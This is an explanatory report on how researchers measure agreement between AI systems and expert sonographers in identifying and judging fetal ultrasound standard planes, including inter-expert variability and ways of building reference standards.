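# Measuring agreement between AI and expert sonographers on fetal ultrasound planes

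## What the AI system and the sonographer each decide

The mid-trimester anomaly scan is an ultrasound examination of the fetus about halfway through pregnancy, and most countries offer it routinely. A sonographer moves a handheld probe across the woman's abdomen, checks the fetus part by part for structural abnormalities, and takes measurements that serve as a baseline for later growth. The sonographer also freezes the live video to save a set of still images. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now recognise these images, and some can pick them out of the video on their own. Researchers mostly test such systems by comparing their answers with a specialist's. The meaning of the resulting score depends on which decision the system made and which question the specialist answered, and studies differ on both.

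### The scan and its standard planes

The current practice guideline from the International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology, ISUOG (2022), places the scan between about 18 and 24 weeks. In England, the National Health Service guidance *20-week screening scan*, last updated in May 2025, sets a narrower window of 18 weeks to 20 weeks 6 days. Sonographers there check for 11 conditions and must archive six images: two of the head, and one each of the lips, abdomen, thigh bone and spine. They must also examine a series of heart views but need not save them, so a study built on archived English scans may contain few heart images.

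Each of those images shows a standard plane, a defined cross-section of the fetus that a scan protocol requires. Sonographers recognise it by the structures that must be visible and sometimes by those that must be absent. For the abdominal circumference, ISUOG asks for a slice as circular as possible, with the stomach visible and the umbilical vein at the level of the portal sinus, a vessel inside the liver. The kidneys should not be visible; if they are, the slice is too low.

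The transventricular and transthalamic planes are particularly hard to tell apart. Both are horizontal slices through the fetal head, parallel to each other, and a small movement of the probe leads from one to the other. The transthalamic plane is slightly nearer the neck. According to the ISUOG (2020) brain-screening guideline, both planes show the front horns of the lateral ventricles (the brain's paired fluid chambers) and the cavum septi pellucidi, a small fluid-filled space on the midline. They differ in the structures visible further back. The transventricular plane shows the atrium, the rear part of the ventricle, which contains a bright tuft of tissue called the choroid plexus. Sonographers measure the width of the atrium in this plane, and 10 mm or more is suspicious. The transthalamic plane shows the hippocampal gyri and the thalami, two masses of tissue on either side of the midline.

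Guidelines differ on which plane to use for head circumference, so the same saved image can meet one protocol but not another. ISUOG's 2020 document describes the transthalamic plane as a frequent addition, mostly for measurement, and allows head circumference to be measured on either that plane or the transventricular plane. Its 2022 document includes the transthalamic plane in the basic examination and gives landmarks for head circumference at the level of the thalami. The English guidance calls for the head circumference and the atrium in one image, which points to the transventricular plane.

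### Operators and assessors

Yaqub, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Quality‐improvement program for ultrasound‐based fetal anatomy screening using large‐scale clinical audit*, reviewed a year of anomaly scans at a large UK teaching hospital. Twenty-two sonographers (the operators) performed 6,257 examinations. Twelve other experienced sonographers from different hospitals (the assessors) then judged the 103,501 saved images using an online tool.

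The operator who performs a scan and the assessor who reviews its images may have the same training, but they work from different information. The operator watches a moving picture, can tilt the probe, and can wait for the fetus to turn over. The assessor sees one still frame, for an average of 24 seconds in this audit, and cannot ask for a better one. When assessors in the audit disagreed about which views a scan contained, it was most often over the transventricular head view. Yaqub and colleagues suspected the cause was the hospital's protocol, which did not make clear which of the two head planes to store.

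### Four tasks with one name

Papers use "plane identification", "detection" and "classification" loosely, for at least four different jobs.

| Task | What the AI receives | What the AI outputs | What the specialist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | One saved image | A probability for each plane on a fixed list; the highest wins | Which plane is this? |
| Finding | Video, frame by frame | A plane or "background" for every frame, or the best frame for each plane | Is this frame the plane the system says it is? |
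| Judging | One image of a known plane | Acceptable or unacceptable, or a score against a checklist | Does this image meet the protocol's criteria? |
| Measuring | One image, usually an acceptable one | A length or circumference in millimetres | Where do the measuring marks go, and what is the result? |

Naming the plane is the easiest of these decisions. For *Evaluation of deep convolutional neural networks for automatic classification*, Burgos-Artizzu, Coronado-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2020) collected 12,400 images from 1,792 patients at two hospital sites in Barcelona and sorted them into six categories: abdomen, brain, femur, thorax, the mother's cervix, and "other". Their best neural network misclassified 6.2% of the 5,271 test images, compared with 5.1% and 6.5% for two trained research technicians. On the harder task of telling three brain planes apart, the network's error rate rose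 to 25.0% and the technicians' to 15.9% and 17.0%. A clinician had already removed badly cut images of the five main planes, so the network was not tested on them.

Naming a plane starts with an image that somebody chose to save, as Baumgartner, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SonoNet*, but finding one in video means picking out the frame as well. Their network had to find 13 standard views in complete examinations, which averaged over 13 minutes and 20,000 frames. For frame-by-frame detection, the labels the operator had attached during the scan served as the correct answers, and the test set held about 24 background frames for every standard one. For retrieval, the network picked its most confident frame for each view in each of 110 videos, and two clinicians checked the picks and accepted about 90%. Retrieval is easier because it needs only one good frame from anywhere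 in the video, while live detection has to classify each frame correctly.

After a plane is named, the image must still be judged against the standard for that plane. The UK audit scored transventricular images on seven criteria, including a symmetrical head, a visible atrium, no cerebellum, enough magnification and properly placed calipers (the marks between which the machine measures). An image can be plainly transventricular and still fail several of these, so a high score for naming planes does not show that a system can judge them. Some systems attempt this, and *Artificial intelligence in assisted localization of fetal ultrasound standard planes*, an August 2026 review by Wang, Lei and colleagues, describes one for early-pregnancy facial views. It scores whether structures such as the nasal bone and palate line are complete, and suggests moving the probe if they are not.

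Measuring produces a number, and the comparison is a difference in millimetres. One common route to the head circumference is the formula

HC = 1.62 × (BPD + OFD),

where BPD is the width of the skull and OFD its length from front to back. With a width of 48 mm and a length of 62 mm, the circumference comes to 178 mm. Conventions matter here. Some growth charts rest on a width taken from outer edge to outer edge of the skull, others from outer to inner edge, and the two differ by a few millimetres. An AI system and a specialist could agree entirely about the plane and still report different heads, because each follows a different chart.

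### The two-by-two table

For any yes-or-no decision, a table of four cells holds the whole comparison. Suppose an AI system and one assessor each judge the same 200 saved images of the transventricular plane (the numbers are invented):

| | Assessor: acceptable | Assessor: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI: acceptable** | 176 | 6 | 182 |
| **AI: unacceptable** | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| **Total** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

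*Agreement* is the share of images on which the two gave the same answer, whoever was right: (176 + 14) / 200, or 95%.

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly acceptable images that the system accepts. If the assessor is always right, the system's sensitivity is 176 / 180, or 97.8%.

*Specificity* is the share of truly unacceptable images that the system rejects. On the same assumption it is 14 / 20, or 70%.

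*Positive predictive value* is the percentage of system-accepted images that the sonographer also accepted. Here it is 176 / 182, or 96.7%. Computer scientists call this measure "precision" and call sensitivity "recall".

Despite 95% agreement, the system accepted six of the 20 images that the assessor would have rejected. Overall agreement depends mostly on the acceptable images because they make up 90% of the sample. A program that accepted every image would reach 90% agreement with a specificity of zero. Chance-corrected statistics such as Cohen's kappa are designed to address this problem, but they have complications of their own.

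Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, and it can fall sharply in video when a view is rare. The SonoNet test set held 92 frames of the facial profile among roughly 109,000 others. The network found 91% of the profile frames and wrongly flagged only about one in a thousand of the others. That still produced about 100 false alarms, more than the number of profiles it found, so its positive predictive value for that view was 46%.

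Each of these figures is an estimate from a sample and should have a *confidence interval*, a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. With Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, the interval for the 95% agreement above is about 91% to 97%. The specificity is based on only 20 images, and its interval is 48% to 85%. Both calculations assume that the images are independent. Images from the same operator usually are not, and in that case the intervals should be wider.

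### What "95% accurate" usually means

Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all defined against a truth that does not depend on the raters. *Accuracy*, for example, is the share of answers that are true. But the columns of the table above are labeled "assessor", and relabeling them "truth" would not change any of the numbers.

The same table can result from different levels of AI accuracy. Suppose the assessor got 10 of the 200 images wrong, and the AI system disagreed with the assessor on 10 images. If those are the same 10, the system was right every time and its accuracy is 100%. If they are 10 different images, the system made 10 errors where it disagreed with the assessor and 10 more where it repeated the assessor's mistakes, so its accuracy is 90%.

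Plane studies nearly always use expert judgment as the reference standard. A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, and an examination after birth can show whether a baby has a heart defect, but no comparable test can show whether a saved image was an acceptable transventricular plane. The protocol lists the landmarks, and a person has to judge whether the image meets it. In the Barcelona study, the "true class" of an image is the label that one senior clinician gave it. The network's 6.2% error therefore means that it disagreed with that clinician on some 330 images, and the technicians' errors are counted the same way. The clinician's own error rate is zero by definition, so a more accurate system would be marked wrong each time it correctly disagreed with the clinician.

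Many studies have used that single set of labels because Burgos-Artizzu and colleagues released the images publicly. In their systematic review, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026) found that 44 of the 78 included studies used the dataset or its derivatives.

When Baumgartner and colleagues checked SonoNet's false alarms for the facial profile and one of the spine views, they found that a very large fraction were correct. Operators pass through these views many times in a scan without labelling them, so good profile frames had been labelled as background. The 46% precision measured agreement with an incomplete set of labels, and they called their precision figures a lower bound. Scores can also be too high, because a network trained on one specialist's labels may learn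 that specialist's habits and then score well for repeating them.

In a paper about fetal planes, "95% accurate" usually means that the AI system gave the same answer as a specialist 95% of the time. That figure is still useful, but how useful depends on how often a second specialist would have given the same answer. The Barcelona technicians' answers suggest that people disagree fairly often on the brain planes.

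### Where the technology stands in 2026

Naming the plane in a tidy saved image is close to routine for AI systems. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp pooled 41 studies and found a balanced accuracy of 0.93. This measure is the share of images named correctly, averaged over the planes so that common ones do not dominate. In the studies that also tested on images from a hospital outside the training data, accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that current systems match or surpass human experts, but they list performance in new settings as an open problem. Neighbouring brain planes remain hard to tell apart. In *Challenging DINOv3 Foundation Model under Low Inter-Class Variability*, Conti, Rosati and colleagues (2025) adapted a large general-purpose vision model to fetal ultrasound and tested it on the Barcelona brain images. Its best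 F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 overall and 0.66 for the transventricular plane, the weakest of the three.

There is less evidence from working clinics so far. In a trial described in King's College London's *AI could help sonographers identify abnormalities in unborn babies more quickly*, AI assistance shortened 20-week scans by over 40%. A further randomised trial, listed in the ISRCTN registry as *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026), was still recruiting in June 2026. Its primary outcomes are scan duration and the detection rate of congenital anomalies.

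## How far expert sonographers agree with one another

The largest comparison of sonographers judging the same fetal images comes from the UK hospital audit by Yaqub and colleagues at the University of Oxford. Over two years, 12 assessors reviewed about 257,000 saved images, with two assessors independently reading a random 10%. The pairs agreed 95.1% of the time on which view an image showed, but only 82.7% of the time on whether it met a given quality criterion, such as a visible stomach or correctly placed calipers.

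An AI system that matches one sonographer's plane names 95% of the time agrees with that person about as often as a second sonographer would. For quality judgments, 95% agreement would be far higher than the agreement between trained sonographers.

### The Oxford audit, criterion by criterion

The conditions favoured agreement. All 12 assessors attended a training day, practised on a large number of examples, and scored each image against a written list of four to seven criteria. Their agreement still varied a great deal:

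| View | Agreement on the view | Agreement on quality criteria | Most agreed criterion | Least agreed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, transventricular | 92.1% | 87.0% | No cerebellum visible, 99.3% | Ventricle calipers, 75.8% |
| Head, transcerebellar | 96.5% | 88.0% | Cisterna magna visible, 95.0% | Cavum septi pellucidi visible, 79.5% |
| Abdomen | 96.5% | 83.6% | Stomach visible, 94.4% | Circumference calipers, 69.4% |
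| Femur | 98.8% | 82.2% | Angle of the beam, 94.3% | Magnification, 68.0% |
| Spine | 93.7% | 75.4% | Middle of the spine visible, 81.3% | Fluid visible beyond the skin, 69.1% |
| Face (lips) | 96.8% | 80.0% | Two nostrils visible, 87.0% | Magnification, 72.1% |

(The transcerebellar plane is a head slice tilted back far enough to show the cerebellum. The cisterna magna is the fluid space behind it.)

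Assessors almost always agreed that an image showed a femur, but on nearly a third of femur images they disagreed about whether the bone was large enough on the screen. They generally agreed most on whether a large structure was present, and less on small landmarks and calipers.

Chance agreement inflates these percentages because most images meet most criteria. In the first year, an average transventricular image met 81% of its criteria. Two assessors who each passed criteria at random at that rate would agree about 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²). Yaqub and colleagues also calculated kappa, but published only the percentages.

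Disagreements on single criteria also add up when two assessors must agree on all seven transventricular criteria. If the disagreements were independent, the assessors would agree on all seven 37% of the time, the product of the seven agreement rates. Real disagreements probably occur more often on the same difficult images, which would raise the figure, but it cannot exceed 75.8%, the rate for the criterion with the least agreement.

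Yaqub and colleagues limited their results to sonographers who had performed at least 30 anomaly scans in each year. They considered auditing only 10 to 20 consecutive scans, but thought this would reveal too little about either the individual or the department. In the first year, 72% of scans contained all six required images. If an auditor checked 15 scans by one sonographer and found 11 complete, the 95% confidence interval would run from 48% to 89%, too wide to distinguish a poor performer from a very good one. With 237 scans, the median per sonographer that year, an observed rate of 72% would have an interval of 66% to 77%. Reading every scan took nearly 900 hours a year.

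### Verdicts on a whole image

AI studies often need a single judgment of whether each image is acceptable. Experts agreed 79.4% of the time on whether fetal images followed the protocol, according to a 2023 conference abstract by Papageorghiou and colleagues, cited in *Intra‐ and interobserver agreement of proposed objective transvaginal ultrasound image‐quality scoring system* (Deslandes, Avery and colleagues, 2025).

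Agreement can be lower on difficult images. *Towards automated extraction of 2D standard fetal head planes from 3D ultrasound* (Skelton, Matthew and colleagues, 2021) compared standard head planes that an algorithm extracted from 3D scans with planes that an operator had picked from the same scans. Two observers with more than 20 years' combined experience assessed 29 transventricular and 19 transcerebellar cases without knowing which method had produced each image. They checked each image against a list of criteria, then judged whether it was adequate overall.

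For the transventricular plane, the observers agreed on 24 of the 29 operator-picked images and 24 of the 29 algorithm-picked ones (83% each). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for both methods. For the transcerebellar plane, they agreed on 14 of the 19 operator-picked images (74%, kappa 0.49) and 12 of the 19 algorithm-picked ones (63%, kappa 0.18). The article swaps one observer's transcerebellar counts between the two methods in places, so this report uses the counts that reproduce the article's kappas.

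These figures are all rough because there were so few images. The pregnancies were also further along than at a normal anomaly scan, averaging 26 weeks and reaching 32, when the hardening skull casts shadows over the brain. The comparison included only cases in which both observers had already accepted the ordinary 2D image, so it can't be used to estimate how often observers agree on ordinary images.

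First-trimester scans allow a comparison across the whole fetus. In *Organ-specific learning curves of sonographers performing first-trimester anatomical screening* (Bardi, Bakker and colleagues, 2023), two fetal medicine experts independently scored 64 logbooks, each holding the images from one scan at 12 to 13 weeks. An organ passed if its images earned at least 70% of the available points. The table gives the experts' agreement on whether each organ passed and the intraclass correlation (ICC) of their scores, the share of the variation that comes from real differences between logbooks.

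| Organ | Agreement on pass or fail | ICC | Logbooks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 92.0% | 0.80 | 70% |
| Skull | 89.0% | 0.72 | 88% |
| Heart | 87.5% | 0.91 | 46% |
| Abdominal wall | 80.0% | 0.79 | 60% |
| Limbs | 77.2% | 0.74 | 69.5% |
| Diaphragm | 76.5% | 0.74 | 40.5% |
| Stomach | 75.6% | 0.62 | 85% |
| Face | 75.0% | 0.72 | 29% |
| Kidneys | 75.0% | 0.68 | 69% |
| Spine | 75.0% | 0.55 | 38% |
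| Neck | 73.4% | 0.56 | 39% |
| Bladder | 71.2% | 0.54 | 54% |

The ICCs are imprecise; for the bladder, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.72. Still, pass-or-fail agreement between experts is between 71% and 80% for most organs, close to the 79.4% for mid-trimester images.

### Higher agreement in France

*Feasibility of a Standardised Mid‐Trimester Ultrasound Protocol* (Bultez, Salomon and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher agreement in a French study called FLASH. A panel of 28 experts cut a list of 145 possible criteria to 73 in three rounds of rating. Then 88 operators each submitted five consecutive scans, for a total of 9,849 images, and scored their own images. One expert scored the same images, and neither the operators nor the expert saw the other's scores until both had finished. Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that is more reliable than kappa when nearly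 every image passes, was above 0.80 for 70 of the 73 criteria. The lowest value was 0.67, for whether an adrenal gland was visible in the abdominal view.

FLASH measured agreement between operators and one expert, not between two independent assessors. The operators had watched the live scan, so they could know that a structure was there even if the saved image showed it poorly. They had also volunteered and knew that an expert would be checking.

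The expert judged that 64 of the 73 criteria were met in more than 90% of images, so there were few failures to disagree about. All three criteria with an AC1 below 0.80 were among the other nine. The expert saw the adrenal gland in 64% of images, the front of the corpus callosum (the bridge between the brain's halves) in 61%, and the right ventricle of the heart in one additional view in 80%. A study with more bad images would probably find lower agreement, even with the same criteria and the same people.

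### Why two experts give different answers

A protocol sometimes allows two answers, as the Oxford hospital's apparently did over which head plane to save. Under Skelton and colleagues' checklist, an image could fail a minor item, such as symmetry, and still be adequate overall, so two observers could tick the same boxes and disagree about whether the image was adequate.

Many criteria also set a cutoff on a continuous quantity. The Oxford magnification rule required the structure to fill at least 30% of the screen. An image at 10% or 60% is easy to judge, but near 30% a small error in estimating by eye changes the answer. That may be why agreement on magnification was 92.5% for transventricular heads, which usually fill much of the screen, and only 68.0% for femurs.

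Herman, Maymon and colleagues (1998) saw the same pattern in *Nuchal translucency audit*, where reviewers sorted images of the fluid at the back of the fetal neck into quality groups. Each pair of reviewers chose the same group for 66% to 74% of images and neighbouring groups for the rest.

Without a stated cut-off, evaluators can draw the line between pass and fail almost anywhere. In *Reproducibility of a quantitative system for assessing the quality of diagnostic ultrasound* (Iared, Puchnick and colleagues, 2018), two evaluators reviewed 30 general ultrasound examinations. One failed six of them for inadequate depth and the other failed five, but kappa was zero. These figures imply that the evaluators agreed on only one failure.

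Poor image quality is another likely cause of disagreement. Bardi and colleagues blamed it for the moderate agreement on the spine, since only 44% of spine images clearly showed the skin over the spine. But their table suggests that image quality isn't the whole explanation, because heart landmarks were shown correctly only 30% of the time, yet the heart had the highest ICC of any organ. Experts can agree to fail an image that is plainly bad, and are more likely to disagree when a structure is half visible.

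Some assessors are stricter than others. Deslandes and colleagues asked six specialists to score 150 images of the uterus and ovaries from 1 (reject) to 4 (optimal), and to score them again at least a week later. The average score ranged from 2.6 for the strictest rater to 3.5 for the most lenient in the first round, and from 2.8 to 3.5 in the second. The two sonographers in the group were each fairly consistent between rounds, with weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, of 0.61 and 0.71. The weighted kappa between the two sonographers was 0.21. The exact values may not apply to fetal images, because normal pelvic anatomy varies more than the standard fetal planes do.

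Experts also sometimes disagree with their own earlier verdicts. Skelton and colleagues showed their observers some of the images again after two weeks. One observer gave the same verdict as before on 8 of 11 transventricular images, and the other on 6 of 11. On five transcerebellar images, neither observer repeated any verdict. Five images are too few to prove much, but Skelton and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers changed their judgement of fetal head images in up to 25% of cases.

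This inconsistency limits how well two people can agree. Suppose two assessors share the same standard, but each makes random errors on 5% of images. Each would repeat their own verdict about 90% of the time, and they would agree with each other at the same rate. Discussing the criteria further would not help unless it also made each assessor more consistent.

### What training and clearer criteria can change

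An ambiguous protocol is the easiest of these problems to fix. After the first year of the Oxford audit, the hospital updated its protocol and put up posters of the six required views in every scan room. Yaqub and colleagues pooled the double readings from both years, so readers cannot tell whether agreement on the transventricular view improved.

Written criteria also improve agreement. Molloholli, Napolitano and colleagues (2019) found that reviewers of Doppler images, which show blood flow, agreed better when they used a six-item checklist than when they judged overall impression. The adjusted kappa was 0.47 for overall impression, while for the individual checklist items it ranged from 0.65 for the angle of the beam to 0.97 for the anatomical site. *First-trimester fetal nasal bone audit* (2009) found that defined criteria with a numerical score improved agreement both between experts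 and between one expert's repeated readings.

However, part of a checklist's advantage can come from how researchers count agreement. In *Feasibility and reproducibility of an image‐scoring method for quality control*, Salomon, Bernard and colleagues (2006) had three reviewers score 300 measurement images on scales of four or six points. They counted any two scores within one point of each other as good agreement. By this rule, different reviewers agreed in 84% to 90% of cases, and reviewers who scored the same images again agreed with their own earlier scores in 90% to 100%. Two reviewers could also fail an image on different criteria and still count as agreeing.

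Joint practice can narrow differences in strictness. Lam, Samson and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of preliminary training on quantitative evaluation of sonographer performance*, found that scores became more reproducible after a preliminary training period. Deslandes and colleagues gave their raters written instructions but held no calibration meeting, and they thought a meeting might have raised agreement.

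Experts who write the scoring criteria together can agree very closely. In *Clinical audit for first-trimester ultrasound screening* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two experts at a Beijing hospital settled the image criteria and then scored 30 logbooks from 0 to 3 on each view. Their kappas ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. The precision of those figures is unclear because several of the printed confidence intervals do not contain the corresponding kappa.

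Training does not remove all disagreement. The Oxford assessors had both a training day and written criteria, and still disagreed on about one quality verdict in six. Some images are borderline however well assessors know the rule. Software could make magnification less subjective by measuring the percentage of the screen filled, but no measurement settles whether a faint landmark counts as visible. Training assessors doesn't help with a blurred image either. The operator has to acquire a better one, or the assessor needs the option of answering "cannot tell".

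Random slips partly cancel out when many judgements go into one score. Ursem, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *An audit of second-trimester fetal anomaly scans*, had four reviewers score 12 logbooks, each out of 56 points, and the ICC of the totals was 0.97. Salomon, Winer and colleagues (2008), in *A score‐based method for quality control of fetal images*, found an ICC of 0.86 between two reviewers on totals of up to 32 points, and 0.98 for repeated readings by the same reviewer. Such figures suit a study that grades sonographers, but we can infer little from them about whether two experts would accept the same image.

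### Realistic agreement for each task

For trained experts working from a written protocol, the evidence supports roughly these ranges:

| Task | Realistic agreement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the view in a saved image | 92–99%, about 95% overall | Yaqub and colleagues |
| Telling neighbouring brain planes apart | About 83–92% | The Barcelona technicians against one clinician; the transventricular view in Yaqub and colleagues |
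| Deciding whether a large structure is visible | About 90–99% | Yaqub and colleagues |
| Judging small landmarks, magnification or calipers | About 70–90% | Yaqub and colleagues |
| Accepting or rejecting a whole image | About 75–85%; 60–75% for difficult images | Papageorghiou and colleagues' abstract; Skelton and colleagues; Bardi and colleagues |
| Totalling the scores of a whole scan | ICC of about 0.85–0.97 | Salomon and colleagues; Ursem and colleagues |

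The ranges for whole images are the least certain because they rest on small studies and a conference abstract. Agreement will usually be higher where nearly all the images are good, as in FLASH, and lower where many are borderline. The table has no row for finding a plane in video because the assessors in these studies judged saved images rather than searching recordings. Measurements in millimetres need a different kind of summary because two experts almost never get exactly the same number.

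## How specialist judgements become a reference standard

When trained sonographers accept or reject a saved fetal image as a whole, they disagree on roughly one image in five. Researchers who score an AI system against specialists have to decide how to handle those images. They can use one sonographer's judgement, take a vote, have the sonographers discuss the image, ask someone senior, or keep the conflicting judgements in the data. Each method can produce a different reference standard from the same images, and therefore a different score for the same AI system.

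The time required also differs. Suppose three assessors each accept or reject the same 1,000 images, taking 24 seconds per reading, the average in the Oxford audit. If any two of them agree on 80% of the images, the three possible pairs will produce about 600 disagreements in total. Each image that splits the assessors two against one accounts for two of those disagreements, so about 300 images will be split.

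| Scheme | Readings | Hours of reading | What happens when assessors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 1,000 | 7 | Nobody finds out |
| Two experts, with a senior reader for disagreements | 2,200 | 15 | The senior reader decides |
| Three experts, majority vote | 3,000 | 20 | Two outvote one |
| Three experts, discussion to consensus | 3,000 | 20, plus meetings on 300 images | They talk until all three agree |
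| Three experts, all labels kept | 3,000 | 20 | The image counts as one-third or two-thirds acceptable |

### One expert's label

The widely used Barcelona dataset from 2020 relies on one senior clinician's labels. Burgos-Artizzu and colleagues drew its "other" category at random from the images that the clinician had neither assigned to a main plane nor rejected for poor quality. A good femur image that the clinician overlooked could therefore have been labelled "other", and a network that classified it as a femur would have been scored as wrong.

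This approach is attractive because it is fast. The two research technicians in that study took 3.5 seconds per image, a pace at which one person could label all 12,400 images in about 12 hours. The planned public release included the technicians' labels for the test images, so later researchers could compare a network with three people instead of one.

Labels can take even less work if the operator has already typed them, as with SonoNet. *Whole examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* likewise uses plane names and measurements extracted from the frames that sonographers had frozen. Each label then comes from the person who chose the frame, with no second opinion.

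One expert's habits can also shape what an AI system learns. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) describes a skin cancer tool that researchers trained twice, once on one dermatologist's labels and once on a consensus of several. The two versions found the same set of visual patterns in only 55.5% of the test images, and differed on two or more patterns in almost 13%. This does not show which version was more accurate, but researchers with only one dermatologist's labels could not have detected the difference.

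### Majority vote

In a majority vote, several assessors label every image without seeing one another's answers, and the most common answer for each image becomes the reference standard. This prevents one careless reading or one unusually strict assessor from determining the label alone.

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded a test set of 1,958 retinal photographs for damage from diabetes. They then discussed every image on which they differed until all three agreed. Judged against that consensus, each specialist alone had identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of the moderate or worse cases, compared with 88.1% by majority vote.

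The vote missed the other 11.9% because most of the panel had made the same mistake. At least one specialist must have graded each of those cases differently, since the panel discussed only the images they disagreed on. If all three had overlooked the same lesion, the error would have stayed in the final standard.

A vote also needs a majority. Three people always produce one when they answer yes or no, but may not when they choose from a long list. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) compared the answers of three-dermatologist panels and found complete disagreement on 35% of the data in one collection and 41% in another. Naming a fetal plane is easier, but three assessors could still give three different answers for an image that lies between the standard brain planes.

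A study can use many experts without having several of them label each image. In *Performance of AI for Automatic Detection and Localization of Fetal Ultrasound Views and Structures*, Morisset, Amabile and colleagues (2026) tested quality-control software on 34,001 images from 69 centres in the USA, Europe and Africa. Four of the five authors work at Sonio, a company in Paris. Eighteen expert sonographers set the reference standard. Measured against it, the software's sensitivity for second- and third-trimester views was 90.6% (confidence interval 90.2% to 90.9%).

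The conference abstract does not report how many sonographers labelled each image, how they settled disagreements, or whether they could see the software's answers. If each image had one label, each of the 18 sonographers read about 1,900 images, and the reference standard for any image was one person's judgement. With three labels per image, each would have read about 5,700. The confidence interval is narrow because there were many images, and it would be about as narrow either way.

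### Discussion and senior readers

Discussion works best when one assessor can point to something the others missed. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the test photographs, and examined why their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus. The most common causes were missed microaneurysms (36%), which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and image artifacts (20%), which often come from dust or the lens. Similarly, a sonographer could settle some disagreements about a faint cavum septi pellucidi by showing colleagues where it is.

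Discussion also revealed that, for one diagnosis, some of the retina specialists had been counting fatty deposits up to twice as far out as the protocol allowed. The group corrected this and reassessed the affected images. A vote would have hidden the problem, or favoured the wrong rule if two of the three specialists had been using it.

The choice of standard affected what the researchers could learn about their AI. They measured its performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. Sharper input images raised the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when the consensus was the standard, but barely raised it when the majority vote was the standard.

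Consensus grading takes a lot of specialist time, so Krause and colleagues used it only where it mattered most, for the 1,958 test photographs and 3,737 others used for tuning. More than 1.6 million training photographs kept their ordinary grades.

A confident or senior member can also sway the others, so that the agreed answer reflects one opinion but appears to reflect three. The 88.1% does not show that the consensus was right, because the same three specialists produced both the votes and the final answers. They said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than in everyday practice, so a clinician could fall short of this standard and still be doing normal, competent work.

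Bringing in a senior reader only for disagreements takes less specialist time. In *Intelligent quality assessment of ultrasound images for fetal nuchal translucency measurement*, two radiologists with over 15 years of obstetric experience sorted first-trimester images into standard and non-standard sections. When they differed, they consulted a third with over 20 years of experience.

For yes-or-no questions, a senior reader can judge only the images on which the first two readers disagree, without seeing their answers. This produces the same standard as a majority vote of all three, with about a quarter less reading. However, it doesn't show where the senior reader would have disagreed with both colleagues. In the 1,000-image example, that would be about 100 images if all three readers dissent equally often.

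A senior reader who sees the earlier labels may judge the annotator as well as the image. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who go through one annotator's work at a time quickly form an opinion of that annotator. They may then overlook mistakes by someone they trust and be too harsh on someone they don't. Hiding the annotators' names and mixing their images would reduce this bias.

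### Keeping every label

All of these schemes give each image a single answer, which discards information about how sure the experts were. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) point out that a majority vote treats an image with six positive votes out of ten the same as one with ten out of ten. They propose keeping the fraction of positive votes, so that an image two of three assessors accept counts as two-thirds acceptable and one-third unacceptable.

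The AUC can take such fractions directly. Let p be the fraction of assessors who accepted an image, and look at every pair in which the AI scored image j above image i:

soft AUC = sum of pⱼ × (1 − pᵢ) over those pairs, divided by (sum of all p) × (sum of all 1 − p).

Suppose all three assessors accept image A, two accept B and none accepts C, and the AI ranks the images in that order. The pairs contribute 1/3 (A above B), 1 (A above C) and 2/3 (B above C), for a total of 2. The divisor is 5/3 × 4/3, or 20/9, so the soft AUC is 0.90. With majority labels, A and B are acceptable and C is not, so the ordinary AUC is 1. No ranking of these images can score above 0.90 on the soft version because the experts disagreed about B.

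Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on skin photographs and chest X-rays. Switching to soft scores often changed which network ranked first. Rankings from soft scores were also more stable when the researchers repeatedly resampled the annotations.

Experts' doubt can also hide a real difference in skill. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the labels are very uncertain, an expert may score no better against them than someone labelling at random. Rikhye and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. They counted an answer as correct if the right skin condition was among the top three suggestions. In one collection, dermatologists scored 92% and the AI 82% on cases where the panel was unanimous, but 62% and 63% where the panel disagreed completely. Researchers can report results separately for unanimous and split images,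 as Rikhye and colleagues did, without a new formula.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) favours keeping the fractions in training as well, so that a system can learn which images are ambiguous. Lionetti and colleagues think this might improve soft scores but say the evidence is still missing. With only three assessors, the fractions are also crude. A value of two-thirds may mean that the image is borderline, or that one assessor is strict or was careless, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone. Sonographers also still need a yes or a no to decide whether to take another picture.

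### Blind labelling or confirmation

Assessors can label an image blind, without knowing the AI's answer, or they can see the answer and accept or reject it, which is called confirmation. Confirmation is quicker and resembles how clinics may use the software, but it makes the reference standard depend partly on the system under test, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring).

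Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, measured anchoring in 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings with help from an AI tool. Eleven saw the tool's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the tool's and could revise. Those who saw the tool's answers from the start accepted 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% in the other group.

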